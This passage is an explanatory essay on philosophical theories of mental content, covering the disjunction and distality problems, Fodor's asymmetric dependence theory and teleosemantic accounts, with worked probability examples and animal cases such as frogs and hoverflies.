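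- *Any increase*: P(dog given X) is higher than P(dog). This is equivalent to P(X given dog) being higher than P(X), so there is only one version.
- *Highest probability*: P(dog given X) is higher than the corresponding figure for any rival meaning, or, in another version, P(X given dog) is.
- *Largest increase*: P(dog given X) − P(dog) is larger than the corresponding figure for any rival, or, in another version, P(X given dog) − P(X) is.

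This makes seven theories. Joining two or more of them with "and" gives another 120, and joining them with "or" gives 120 more.

Roche and Sober set a low standard for handling the disjunction problem. A theory passes if it selects "dog" over both "fox" and "dog or fox" on at least one set of probabilities where foxes sometimes accompany X. Five of the seven theories pass and two fail. One of the two requires P(dog given X) to be 1, which is impossible if foxes sometimes accompany X. The other requires P(dog given X) to be the highest probability, which is impossible because the disjunction always has a higher one.

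However, a theory can pass and still give strange results. If X means whatever has the largest increase in probability given X, its meaning depends on how common dogs are among everything the person meets. Suppose the person also meets 100 ducks, none of which triggers X. Given X, the probability of a dog rises from 0.40 to 0.92, an increase of 0.52. The probability of "dog or fox" rises from 0.50 to 1, an increase of 0.50, so X means "dog". But if the person meets 900 ducks, the increases are 0.84 for "dog" and 0.90 for "dog or fox", so X means "dog or fox". The person responds to dogs and foxes exactly as before, and it seems absurd that the number of ducks should change what X means.

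The increase for "dog or fox" is the sum of the increases for "dog" and "fox", as long as nothing is both. The increase for "dog" can therefore be larger than the increase for "dog or fox" only if X makes foxes less probable. With 100 ducks, the probability of a fox falls from 0.10 to 0.08 given X, and with 900 ducks it rises from 0.02 to 0.08. In most ordinary mistakes we would expect a rise, because a fox at dusk is more likely to trigger X than most things are. Roche and Sober also describe a stricter version of the disjunction problem, in which both dogs and foxes raise the probability of X, and this theory always fails on that version.

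They also question Fodor's claim that a symbol correlates better with a disjunction than with either part. His claim is true if "correlation" means the probability of the cause given the symbol, but statisticians use the word for the correlation coefficient. If there are 100 ducks in our example, the coefficient is 0.85 for "dog" and 0.80 for "dog or fox". If there are 900, it is 0.90 for "dog" and 0.87 for "dog or fox". A theory based on this coefficient can therefore assign the content "dog" rather than "dog or fox", at least in cases like ours.

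### The image on the retina

The retinal image causes more trouble for these measures. It raises the distality problem, because it causes X even when the person makes no mistake. Ryder compares this to a car's fuel gauge, which depends on the fuel level in the tank but also on the current in the wire leading to it.

Suppose that 72 of the dogs and 6 of the foxes produce a doggish image on the retina, and that this image always triggers X. Then P(X given image) is 1, against 0.90 for a dog. Roche and Sober prove that the nearer cause always has the higher figure in chains of this kind. They assume that each link in the chain makes the later ones more probable, and that once we know whether the image is present, learning whether there is a dog tells us nothing more about X. It follows that:

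P(X given dog) − P(X) = k × [P(X given image) − P(X)]

where k = [P(image given dog) − P(image)] / [1 − P(image)]

A dog can affect X only through the image. As long as some dogs fail to produce the image, k is less than 1, so a dog raises the probability of X by less than the image does. With 100 ducks, k is 0.84. The image raises the probability of X by 0.61, and a dog raises it by 0.84 × 0.61, or 0.51.

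Roche and Sober quote a more realistic case from Artiga and Sebastián. Scientists usually think that activity in the fusiform face area represents faces. This activity may depend closely on whether a face is present, but it will normally depend even more closely on activity at an earlier stage of vision. If we went by statistical dependence alone, we would conclude that the face area represents activity elsewhere in the brain.

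Six of the seven theories fail on distality. The exception, on which X means whatever has the highest probability given X, can favour "dog" over any single image because dogs produce different images on different occasions. Suppose that 40 of the 78 occurrences of X follow an image of an animal from the side and 38 follow an image from the front. Given X, the probability of a side image is 0.51 and that of a front image is 0.49, while the probability of a dog is 0.92. But the probability of "side image or front image" is 1, so on this theory X means that disjunction instead of "dog". The theory is also one of the two that failed on "dog or fox".

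So none of the seven theories can solve both problems, and Roche and Sober prove that none of the 240 combinations can either. The theory based on the correlation coefficient also fails on distality. Roche and Sober did find one purely probabilistic theory that can solve both problems in their basic form, so they don't claim that all such theories must fail. It compares P(dog given X)² − P(dog)² with the figures for rival meanings. But they see no good reason to square the probabilities, and the theory fails on the stricter version of the disjunction problem.

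Fodor later proposed an answer to the distality problem that doesn't use probabilities. As Ryder explains it, almost any pattern of stimulation can make someone think of a tuba, including patterns produced by a report in any language they understand. Fodor holds that an open-ended disjunction of such patterns can't appear in a law, so it can't be what the symbol means. Ryder notes that this doesn't work for hard-wired perception, where thinking plays no part in linking the stimulus to the symbol. Where it does work, it depends on a view about which disjunctions can appear in laws, much like the view Fodor used against "N1 or N2".

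### Rupert's best test theory

Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, also limits the possible meanings in advance, considering only natural kinds, and compares them by their success rates. The success rate of dogs for the symbol X is the number of occasions on which a dog triggered X in the person, divided by the number on which a dog triggered any symbol. X applies to the members of whichever natural kind has the highest rate.

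A kind's success rate for a symbol is how often its members trigger that symbol when they trigger any symbol, rather than the share of the symbol's occurrences that they cause. Rupert supposes that horses cause only 5 percent of his "horse" thoughts, and that conversation and trains of thought cause most of the rest. But when a horse triggers a symbol in him, it is almost always "horse", so the success rate of horses may be above 99 percent.

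The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the theory with an imaginary record of someone's encounters with three natural kinds. For one of the person's symbols, the record is:

| Kind | Encounters | Times the symbol occurred | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| K2 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| K3 | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The symbol means K2, although K1 triggered it more often. These numbers are too small to settle much. If K1 and K2 were equally good at triggering the symbol, and it occurred on seven of the nine encounters, there would be a 42 percent chance that those seven included all three encounters with K2. Rupert suggests using statistical significance to decide how large a difference has to be, so he would presumably want a longer record.

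Rupert's use of success rates favours symbols that respond whenever the right thing turns up over symbols that respond only to the right thing. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has argued that which kind of reliability is more useful depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A hungry predator that loses little by attacking the wrong animal needs a symbol that prey almost always triggers. If a mistaken attack could kill the predator, it needs a symbol that almost nothing except prey triggers. Rupert replies that this reasoning suits animals that respond to a symbol with one fixed behaviour, whereas people usually deliberate before they act. He adds that a success rate only has to be higher than its rivals, so prey could fix the symbol's meaning even if it triggered the symbol on just one occasion in ten.

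The theory covers only simple symbols for natural kinds, and only when the person has no intentions that help fix what the symbol refers to. Rupert's main example is an infant's symbol for objects, and he doubts that the theory covers most adults' symbols for familiar kinds such as horses.

Even within this scope, Rupert's account might select an unwanted cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a young child may think of a pig more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on seeing a pig. If the question belongs to a natural kind that linguists study, the child's "pig" symbol would mean the question. Retinal images are also a problem, since every dog that a person recognises by sight produces one. Dogs can't have a higher success rate than the images, so Rupert has to deny that the images form a natural kind. But he counts any kind that is useful in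 a successful science of the right sort, and vision scientists might have a use for kinds of retinal image.

### Which groupings can be meanings

Much of the case against "dog or fox" also depends on the restriction to natural kinds. Suppose that every animal in the example triggers some symbol, and that our person meets another 80 foxes in good light, none of which triggers X. Foxes then have a success rate of 6 percent, dogs and foxes together have one of 78 in 180, or 43 percent, and dogs have the highest, at 90 percent. But we can narrow the disjunction to dogs and foxes in exactly the circumstances that make foxes look like dogs. If the six foxes that triggered X were the only ones in those circumstances, this group has a success rate of 78 in 86, or 90.7 percent. That is higher than the rate for dogs, so without the restriction the six mistakes would count as correct uses of X.

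Rupert admits that his theory couldn't solve the disjunction problem if it allowed groups like this. He excludes them by assuming that the symbols in question refer only to natural kinds, which he takes to be the kinds that are interesting and useful to successful sciences that don't explain things by thoughts or meanings. He argues mainly that anyone who wants to explain reference in terms of the natural sciences should start with the groupings those sciences provide. We can define the group "every solid object that has ever shattered a car windscreen" without mentioning thoughts, but that group is very unlikely to appear in the laws of physics or biology.

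Rupert also argues that psychologists explain behaviour better if they assume that people's symbols refer to uniform kinds. He considers the objection that psychologists could then assign "horse" to horses and "cow" to cows without his theory. He answers that success rates show what the good assignments have in common. That is a reason to keep the success rates, but the restriction to natural kinds is still needed to exclude the carefully chosen disjunction.

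Rupert's solution to the problem about content therefore depends on an answer to the problem about predicates, because we need to know which groupings are gerrymandered before we can compare success rates. Some answers would make his theory circular. Goodman's entrenchment depends on how often people have used a predicate to make predictions, and making predictions requires thoughts that already have content. Slater's stability depends partly on the purposes of a science, and purposes have content too. Lewis's perfectly natural properties would suit Rupert better, since they don't depend on what anyone thinks. So would Boyd's mechanisms, unless Craver is right that convention partly determines which mechanisms define a kind.

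It also matters how many groupings count as natural kinds. Rupert considers a male chimpanzee with a simple symbol for female chimpanzees with an oestrus swelling. These females don't seem to form a natural kind, but he could count them as one because they are the overlap of kinds that biologists recognise. He is uneasy about this because other overlaps might have very high success rates and still be the wrong meanings. If our person recognised every adult dog and missed only some puppies, "adult dog" would have a higher success rate than "dog".

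Another of Rupert's rules would help here. If several natural kinds have roughly equal success rates, well above all the others, the symbol applies to all their members. Since adult dogs are dogs, X would still apply to all dogs. The rule also implies that a symbol that jadeite and nephrite trigger equally well applies to both minerals, which seems right for people who can't tell them apart.

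## Fixing content by asymmetric dependence

Rupert could exclude "dog or fox" only by assuming that the symbols refer to natural kinds. Fodor's own solution doesn't start from that assumption or single out normal conditions or a learning period. He accepts that dogs, foxes, questions and stray thoughts all cause the symbol X, and appeals to how these causal links depend on one another. According to Fodor, X means "dog" because dogs would cause X even if foxes didn't, whereas foxes cause X only because dogs do.

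Fodor calls this one-way relation asymmetric dependence. Lancaster University's course notes *Fodor* illustrate it with naming and paging. Nobody can page a person who has no name, but a person can have a name without anyone paging them.

### The three conditions

Fodor published the theory in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and revised it in *A Theory of Content* (1990). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its core is that X means "dog" if:

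1. It is a law that dogs cause X.
2. If anything other than a dog causes X, its doing so depends on the law that dogs cause X, and that law doesn't depend on it in return.
3. This dependence holds at a single time. If dogs stopped causing X now, everything else would stop causing it now.

Putnam explains in *A Theory of Reference* that Fodor means the kind of law geologists use, which allows exceptions, so a few unnoticed dogs don't refute it. Mariano lists two further requirements from the 1990 version: dogs must actually have caused X at some time, and so must something other than dogs. Fodor offers all this only as a sufficient condition for meaning. Addition can't cause anything, for example, so a symbol for addition must get its meaning some other way.

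To apply the theory, we imagine breaking one link and ask whether the other survives:

- *Break the fox link.* The person learns to tell foxes from dogs, even at dusk. Foxes no longer cause X, but dogs still do.
- *Break the dog link.* A doggish look no longer causes X. Foxes caused X only by looking like dogs, so they stop causing it too.

The causal link between foxes and X depends on the link between dogs and X, but not the other way round. X therefore means "dog", and a person who applies it to a fox makes a mistake.

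If X meant "dog or fox", there would have to be a law that both dogs and foxes cause X. That law fails if the person learns to recognise foxes, but dogs still cause X. If dogs stop causing X, the law about dogs and foxes fails too. It therefore depends on the law about dogs, so X can't mean "dog or fox". If someone stopped thinking of sisters as siblings, however, brothers would still trigger their symbol for siblings, and vice versa. Neither link depends on the other, so the theory allows symbols that really are disjunctive.

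The theory also covers the question about Fido, which makes people think of a dog without misleading them. The question causes X only because dogs cause X, so the question isn't part of what X means.

### Salivation at a bell

The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. Food makes a dog salivate. If a bell rings before each meal, the dog comes to salivate at the bell too, but only because food already made it salivate. Without the third condition, the link between bell and salivation would depend asymmetrically on the link between food and salivation, and salivation would mean "food". But salivation isn't a thought about anything. The condition excludes this case because the dependence lies in the past. If at noon food stopped making the dog salivate, the dog would presumably still salivate at the next bell.

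Cummins describes a harder case in *Covariance II*. A tribe needs mice for a potion, but mice are so rare that the children practise on shrews. One child, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and wouldn't recognise one. Nobody would have taught her to respond to shrews if the tribe hadn't wanted mice, and she would have no response to mice if she hadn't practised on shrews. Her responses to shrews and to mice therefore depend on each other, which suggests that her symbol means "shrew or mouse", though Cummins thinks it plainly means "mouse". Fodor replies that only her present dispositions count, however she acquired them.

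Cummins finds this reply ad hoc. One could defend it by saying that what a symbol means now should depend on how it works now. But Fodor can't rely much on that principle, since his 1990 version also requires that dogs have caused X in the past.

### Where to break the link

Dogs and foxes both cause X by way of a doggish look. We can therefore break each chain in two places, either between the animal and the look or between the look and X. Cummins points out, using mice and shrews, that the result depends on which place we choose:

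| What we break | Do dogs still cause X? | Do foxes still cause X? |
|---|---|---|
| The link from the look to X | No | No |
| The link from dogs to the look | No | Yes |
| The link from foxes to the look | Yes | No |

Fodor needs foxes to stop causing X when dogs stop, which happens only if we break the link from the look to X. He also needs dogs to go on causing X when foxes stop, which happens only if we break the link from foxes to the look. If some disease changed the appearance of every dog, dogs would stop causing X but foxes wouldn't. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* generalises this objection. The mechanism that connects a symbol with its proper cause usually has a part that the symbol's other causes don't share. Removing that part breaks the law that is supposed to fix the meaning but leaves the other laws intact.

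Fodor's reply to an objection from Block doesn't answer Cummins's objection. Mariano reports that Block objected that the word "cow" could have meant "tree", in which case trees would cause the word and cows wouldn't. Fodor answered that this would take two changes, breaking the link with cows and adding one with trees, while his theory concerns what would happen if we broke the link with cows and kept everything else the same. That seems a fair answer to Block. But in Cummins's case foxes already cause X, and the disease that changes how dogs look is a single change.

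A defender could specify where to break each link. Cummins admits he has no decisive argument against this, but he doubts that such a carefully adjusted condition would explain why the symbol means "dog".

### Electrodes and images

If X is the firing of certain neurons, a well-placed electrode could cause X, and perhaps a drug or a tumour could too. Their ability to cause X would not depend on dogs causing X, so the second condition fails. If nearly all brain events can be triggered in this way, the theory applies to hardly any symbols.

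Uslu (2024), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, defends Fodor by calling such causes secondary. He argues that a drug couldn't make someone think of a cow if they didn't already know what it is like to see one. That may be true, but it concerns how the person acquired the symbol. Once the neurons are in place, an electrode will make them fire even if cows no longer do, whereas Fodor's third condition requires the electrode to stop working at the same moment. Uslu gives a similar answer about milk, which doesn't look like a cow but makes people think of cows because of the historical connection between the two. This answer has the same weakness, since milk would still remind people of cows on the day all cows changed their appearance.

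The wording of the 1990 version offers a better defence because it covers only things that actually cause X, and most people never have an electrode near the relevant neurons. But if a surgeon had once stimulated those neurons in a patient, the theory could no longer explain why the patient's symbol means "dog", though nobody would expect the operation to change what the patient thinks about.

Sensory images raise a more common problem, since they occur whenever anyone sees a dog. Suppose for simplicity that dogs cause X only through one type of retinal image. If the image stopped causing X, dogs would stop causing it too. If dogs changed their appearance, they would stop causing X, but the image would still cause it. The dog link therefore depends asymmetrically on the image link, so the theory implies that X means the image.

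Dogs cause X through many different sights, sounds and smells. If one of these stopped causing X, dogs would still cause it through the others. The link between dogs and X therefore doesn't depend on the link between X and any single sight, sound or smell, and those links don't depend on the dog link either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there may then be no basic law, in which case the theory gives X no meaning.

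Fodor answers the distality problem by saying that an open-ended list of stimulations can't appear in a law. This would at most prevent X from meaning the whole list. Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, challenge his reasons for thinking that symbols don't mean sensory stimulations. Even if his reasons are good, they don't show that X means "dog", because each image would still cause X if dogs didn't. Boghossian accepts, for the sake of argument, a version of the theory that compares only distant causes with one another. That version can ignore the images only because it assumes from the start that symbols are about distant things.

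### Things nobody can tell apart

If a person can't tell jadeite from nephrite, whatever stops one mineral from causing the person's symbol also stops the other. Each link depends on the other, so the symbol can't mean "jadeite" or "nephrite" under Fodor's conditions. It can't mean "jade" either, because breaking the link with either mineral would break the link with jade. Fodor can reply that his conditions are only sufficient and that the symbol may get its meaning in another way, but his theory then doesn't specify that meaning.

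Requiring that a thing has actually caused the symbol helps with some of these cases. It excludes XYZ, the liquid that resembles water, from what "water" means to people who have only ever met H2O. Boghossian then imagines a third liquid, ABC, which people could distinguish from H2O only in gravity so strong that it would kill them. Lakes and rivers contain traces of ABC, which sometimes cause the symbol for water. We would naturally call ABC an impurity, like iron pyrites in a sample of gold. But Fodor can't exclude it from the symbol's meaning, since it has actually caused the symbol and no human could ever learn to tell it from H2O.

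The requirement also creates a difficulty for symbols for unicorns, because no unicorn has ever caused anything. Uslu defends the reply that such a symbol is built from symbols for horses and horns, which do have causes. This works well for unicorns, but Boghossian objects that the theory would have to treat all symbols for nonexistent things as built from parts, and he sees no reason to think they all are.

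### Does the dependence come from the meaning?

The natural explanation of why a fox can cause X is that X means "dog" and the person takes the fox for a dog. If the meaning of X explains the dependence in this way, the dependence can't also explain the meaning. Fodor can reply that, whatever explains the dependence, he only has to describe it without mentioning meaning. Whether he can do that depends on how we decide what would happen if one of the causal links to X broke.

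Philosophers usually decide this by considering the imagined situations most like the actual one, which they call the nearest possible worlds. Fodor applies this method to "water" as follows:

1. To reach a situation where people's symbol responds to H2O and never to XYZ, we have to make the two liquids distinguishable.
2. To reach a situation where it responds to XYZ and never to H2O, we have to do that and also change people's disposition to apply the symbol only to liquids of the same kind as their local samples.
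3. The XYZ situation requires an extra change, so it is further from the actual one, and the symbol means H2O.

Boghossian replies that the changes needed to make the liquids distinguishable may differ in size. A slight change to the tissue in our nostrils might let us recognise XYZ by a foul smell, while recognising H2O without ever confusing it with anything else might require much larger changes. The XYZ situation could then be nearer in purely physical terms, even though it also involves a change in people's dispositions. We could restore Fodor's result by giving more weight to what people intend by the symbol, but his theory can't appeal to intentions. Boghossian's reply therefore seems to defeat Fodor's argument about distance, which assumes that both liquids would be equally hard to make recognisable.

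Putnam raises a similar problem about people who pretend to be soldiers. If these pretenders didn't cause anyone to say "soldier", the most likely reason might be that the word meant something else, in which case real soldiers wouldn't cause anyone to say it either. Fodor could suppose instead that people had learned to detect every pretender, but Putnam thinks that situation would be very different from the actual one.

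Fodor's theory faces a further problem because almost anything can cause a thought of magpies in a person with suitable beliefs. In Boghossian's example, someone sees a currawong, a bird that looks rather like a magpie, and thinks it is a magpie because she believes there are no currawongs in Australia. He argues that the theory needs a situation in which only magpies cause the magpie symbol, and that describing one would require excluding an endless list of beliefs without mentioning what any of them is about. *Dispositions Indisposed* (2000) likewise argues that what would trigger a symbol can fix its content only if we take account of the person's other mental contents. Fodor would then have to give up his view that each symbol gets its content independently of the others.

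### Using the question in a test

The designers of a pain test have already decided what the test is for, so they don't need asymmetric dependence to settle that. It can still help them to ask which link between a state and a behaviour would break if another link broke. This use of the idea is an inference from Fodor's theory, not something he proposed, and the question remains useful even if he was wrong about meaning.

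Take the sixteen wounded rats that guarded a foot. Suppose a researcher numbs the foot with a local anaesthetic, and twelve rats stop guarding it while four continue. Guarding in those four doesn't depend on nerve signals from the wound, and a stiff joint may explain it. The researcher should also numb the feet of some unwounded rats, in case numbness itself makes a rat hold its foot up.

Cummins's point about where to break a causal chain applies here. A drug that paralyses the leg would stop all sixteen rats from guarding, whatever the cause, so it couldn't separate pain from stiffness. The anaesthetic can separate them because it acts before the point where the two causal paths meet. But it also silences the nociceptors, so the experiment can't show whether guarding depends on pain or only on the nerve signals that precede it.

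It also matters whether a behaviour depends on present or past pain. An animal may avoid a chamber because it remembers being hurt there. A painkiller given today could stop avoidance that depends on present pain, but it probably wouldn't stop avoidance that depends on memory. Avoidance that depends on memory could still be good evidence that the animal has been in pain before.

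## Fixing content by biological function

Teleological theories of content, or teleosemantics, explain meaning by purposes that don't depend on anyone's intentions. A voltmeter gets its purpose from its makers, so a naturalistic theory of content can't appeal to that kind of purpose. A heart, however, is for pumping blood although nobody made it, and it fails at that purpose if it stops pumping. On a simple version of teleosemantics, a state means whatever it has the function of indicating, and it misrepresents when it occurs without that thing.

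### Functions and failures

Most teleosemanticists take a trait's proper function to be whatever earlier traits of its type did that caused natural selection to preserve them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumpingniose, but the noise didn't help animals survive, so making it isn't the heart's function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) gives the example of the pineal gland, whose function is to secrete the hormone melatonin. A damaged gland that can't secrete any still has that function. If we described the gland only by what it causes now, we couldn't say that it was failing.

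The philosopher Larry Wright once proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a counterexample that he came to accept. A man grips a pole, and an electric current runs through him and stops him letting go. His grip continues because it lets the current through, but that is not the grip's function. Requiring a history of selection excludes this case.

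To allow for error, Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A sign indicates a dog only if a dog is there, so indication alone can't be mistaken. But things can fail to perform their functions, so a state with the function of indicating dogs can occur when there is no dog.

Natural selection has probably never favoured a symbol for dogs in particular, but on many versions of the theory learning can also give a state a function. Suppose a child keeps responding to dogs with the symbol X because this helps her find dogs to stroke. X then has the function of indicating dogs. Foxes played no part in that success, so when a fox triggers X at dusk, X has failed to perform its function and the child has made a mistake.

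A state can mean something that is usually absent when the state occurs. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn of danger, and other beavers dive. If nine slaps in ten were false alarms, a slap could still mean danger, because the dives that saved beavers from real danger would explain why beavers slap and dive today. A theory that required danger to be probable when a beaver slaps would get this wrong.

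### What the frog's signal means

A leopard frog flicks out its tongue at any small, dark thing that moves past at the right distance and speed. It can't tell a fly from a pellet, but where frogs evolved, enough of these things were flies. Artiga (2011) admits in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* that real frogs eat other animals too. Philosophers usually ignore this to keep the example simple.

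Some signal in the frog's brain connects the sight with the snap. It could mean "fly", "frog food" or "small, dark, moving thing". A frog that snaps at a pellet makes a mistake if the signal means "fly" or "frog food", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing". The signal's function was supposed to settle which of these it means, but may not, for three separate reasons.

One difficulty is that features can always occur together. Fodor imagined a place where every fly is a small, dark, moving thing and every small, dark, moving thing is a fly. A frog there that snaps at one snaps at the other, so its ancestors' success gives us no reason to prefer either meaning. The disjunction problem returns in the same way, because if no frog had ever encountered a pellet, "fly or pellet" would fit the history as well as "fly" does. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, answers that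 everyone has to separate natural features from ones like grue, so it is unfair to demand a solution from theories of content in particular. That seems right, provided that the solution doesn't itself depend on anyone's thoughts, as Goodman's entrenchment does.

The distality problem also returns. Frogs could respond to flies only by responding to nearer links in the causal chain, such as images on the retina, so selection favoured responding to those too.

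Finally, a trait may owe its success to a whole series of effects. Karen Neander describes antelopes with a new form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood:

1. The new form took up more oxygen.
2. The antelopes could therefore move to higher ground.
3. There they found richer pasture in summer.
4. Better food made them healthier, and better at escaping predators and attracting mates.
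5. They survived longer and had more offspring.

Selection favoured the new haemoglobin because it did all of this, so any of these effects could count as its function. The frog's detector likewise responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them. Catching them fed the frog and so helped it breed. The detector means "small, dark, moving thing" if its function is taken from the start of this series, and "frog food" if its function is taken from later in it.

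This difficulty remains even if many small, dark, moving things aren't flies. Martínez shows in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* that we can't solve it by asking which meaning would have made the signal more useful. Suppose 40 flies and 10 specks of dirt drift past a frog, which snaps at all of them. Each fly adds 5 units to the frog's fitness, and each wasted snap subtracts 1.

| If the signal means | Correct snaps | Mistaken snaps | Total gain |
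|---|---|---|---|
| "fly" | 40, worth 5 each | 10, costing 1 each | 190 |
| "small, dark, moving thing" | 50, worth 3.8 each on average | none | 190 |

Widening the meaning turns ten mistakes into correct snaps of little value, and the total stays the same. Selection depends only on the total.

### Selection for and selection of

The philosopher Elliott Sober uses a toy to show how to find out which features mattered to a process of selection. The toy has three levels separated by two layers of holes, with larger holes in the upper layer. Small red balls, medium blue balls and large yellow balls start at the top, and after a good shake only the small red balls have reached the bottom. There has been selection *of* red balls, since all the balls at the bottom are red, but selection *for* smallness only, because a small green ball would also have fallen through and a large red one would not.

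Several philosophers have applied this test to the frog. If flies had looked different, they argue, frogs would have evolved to detect things with that look. If small, dark things hadn't been flies, frogs wouldn't have evolved to detect them. So selection was for detecting flies. But by the same reasoning, if flies hadn't been food, frogs would have evolved to detect something that was, so the signal should mean "food". Goode and Griffiths extended the argument in 1995. If food hadn't increased fitness, frogs would have evolved to detect whatever did, so the signal should mean "fitness-enhancing thing". Artiga adds that every other representation that evolved would then mean this too.

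Goode and Griffiths thought the argument mistakenly compares features at different levels, as if we asked whether selection was for red balls or for coloured ones. Artiga disagrees, because nothing can be red without being coloured, whereas a fly might not be food. He argues that the colour of Sober's balls had no effect on where they ended up, but the flies' look, their being flies and their being food all contributed to the frogs' success. So Sober's test can show that hearts aren't for thumping, but it can't single out one of several features that all contributed to success.

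Artiga also thinks the argument makes the meaning of the signal depend on irrelevant facts. Suppose flies had lacked the proteins that frogs need. Whether frogs would then have evolved to catch other animals with those proteins depends partly on how fast or poisonous those animals are. It's hard to see how their speed or toxicity could affect what frogs represent now.

### What the tongue needs

Ruth Millikan explains a signal's content through the mechanism that uses the signal, which she calls its consumer. A honeybee's waggle dance, for example, sends other bees to nectar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a dance at 30 degrees clockwise from the vertical corresponds to nectar 30 degrees clockwise from the direction of the sun, and the distance to the nectar is proportional to the length of the dancer's run. Bees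 that follow a dance may find nectar by luck, but they find it in the usual way only if the dance matches the nectar's location by this rule. On Millikan's theory, a signal means the condition that must hold for its consumer to succeed in the way that explains why such consumers exist.

On Millikan's account, the signal that triggers a frog's snapping means "frog food" because the snapping mechanism succeeded by feeding frogs. This excludes nearer causes of the signal, such as images on the retina, because they don't feed frogs. Frogs also needed oxygen, but it is present whether or not the signal occurs, so Millikan's defenders can exclude it by counting only conditions that vary with the signal.

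However, a frog needed more than food to succeed. Catching a fly did not help if the fly carried a fatal infection or if a hungry crow was nearby. Neander argued that on Millikan's theory the signal would have to mean something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan answers that a signal can mean only what its producer can pick up information about, and nothing in the light that reaches a frog distinguishes infected flies from healthy ones.

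Martínez tests this answer on male hoverflies, which chase specks that look like females. Suppose that 1,000 specks pass a male. Of these, 100 are female hoverflies, and 80 of the females are fertile. His detector fires at every female and at 20 other specks. We can then make two comparisons:

- *Among females*: 80 percent of the females that set off the detector are fertile, and so are 80 percent of females in general. The detector seems to carry no information about fertility.
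- *Among all specks*: 67 percent of the specks that set off the detector are fertile females, against 8 percent of specks in general. The detector seems to carry a good deal of information about fertile females.

Millikan relies on the comparison among females, and Martínez sees no principled reason to prefer it. It also seems to rule out too much. The frog snaps at every small, dark, moving thing, so the ones that set off its signal are no more likely to be food than such things in general. If this kind of comparison rules out "fertile female" as the meaning of the hoverfly's signal, it should also rule out "food" as the meaning of the frog's.

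David Papineau tries to narrow a signal's meaning by considering only what its consumer does without help from other parts of the animal. The frog's tongue catches insects and the gut digests them, so he takes the signal to mean "flying insect". Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, asks why the tongue's own function isn't to catch non-poisonous flying insects, since no other part of the frog checks for poison.

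Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with an imaginary species, the kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan's theory implies that the state means "no snorf here". But if someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, these kimu will eagerly approach it. A kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one, so it is hard to believe that it has any thoughts about snorf.

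Millikan accepts that on her theory the state represents the absence of snorf. She argues that a state can be about something other than the feature that triggers it. Otherwise a tortoise couldn't think of a plant as food, because it can't see nutritional value. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But wanting to see red may be a sufficient reason, and it is the reason that predicts where the kimu will go when someone plants the flag.

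### What the eye responds to

Neander's own theory is based on how the frog produces the signal. A visual system has the function of responding to certain things by going into states that those things cause. On her view, a sensory state means whatever the system has the function of responding to with that state. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. The signal therefore means "small, dark, moving thing", and the kimu's state means "red". Neander argues that this also fits vision science better, because scientists usually assume that an animal must represent a thing's visible features before it can represent anything deeper about it.

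The visual system also responds to images on the retina, so Neander adds a condition. The frog responds to the image as a means of responding to the thing in front of it, and not the other way round, so the signal's content is the more distant item. Neander can deny that the content is food, even though frogs respond to dark specks in order to eat, because being food isn't among the causes of the signal. Several critics, including Price and Artiga, question whether the added condition is consistent with the rest of her theory.

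Frogs can still make mistakes on this view. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain that relays sensory signals, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. But a healthy frog that filled its stomach with pellets would make no mistake, which Neander accepts because the frog's visual system would be working as it should. People often make mistakes without any malfunction, but she attributes this to learning and inference, while the frog's reaction is presumably hard-wired. Readers who think a frog full of pellets is mistaken will count this against her theory.

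Neander's theory also covers only sensory states. Tomorrow doesn't cause our thoughts about it, so those thoughts must get their meaning in another way. Even within perception, animals may judge distance by visual cues that merely correlate with it, and Ganson argues that the theory can't explain how the resulting states represent distance.

### The feature that explains the others

Martínez identifies the content with the smallest property cluster that includes all the relevant features, from those the animal can detect to those that benefit it. For the frog, this is roughly "fly". He thinks it is a mistake to choose just one of these features, because selection could produce the frog's detector only if the visible and useful features regularly occurred together and something in the world kept them together. This is close to Boyd's definition of a property cluster, but Martínez has to drop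 Boyd's requirement that a cluster suit the aims of some field of inquiry, because aims themselves have content, which the theory is meant to explain.

Artiga objects that Martínez has no way to keep light patterns on the retina out of the cluster. He also doubts that redness is a cluster at all, though animals seem able to represent it. His own theory uses Millikan's consumers to exclude the light patterns, and then picks the remaining feature that best explains why the others occur together. He applies it to dragonflies, which have nerve cells that fire when a small target moves across the right part of their view. The firing directs their flight, and they catch their prey about 95 percent of the time. If dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, the argument would run as follows:

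1. Past dragonflies succeeded because their targets were mosquitoes, and because these were small, nutritious and able to fly.
2. Being a mosquito explains why a thing is small, nutritious and able to fly.
3. Being small doesn't explain why a thing is nutritious or able to fly, and being nutritious doesn't explain the other features either.
4. "Mosquito" therefore explains the most, and the firing means "mosquito".

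The same reasoning gives "water" as the content for bees that collect water to cool their hives, because being water explains why the stuff is liquid and why it cools things as it evaporates.

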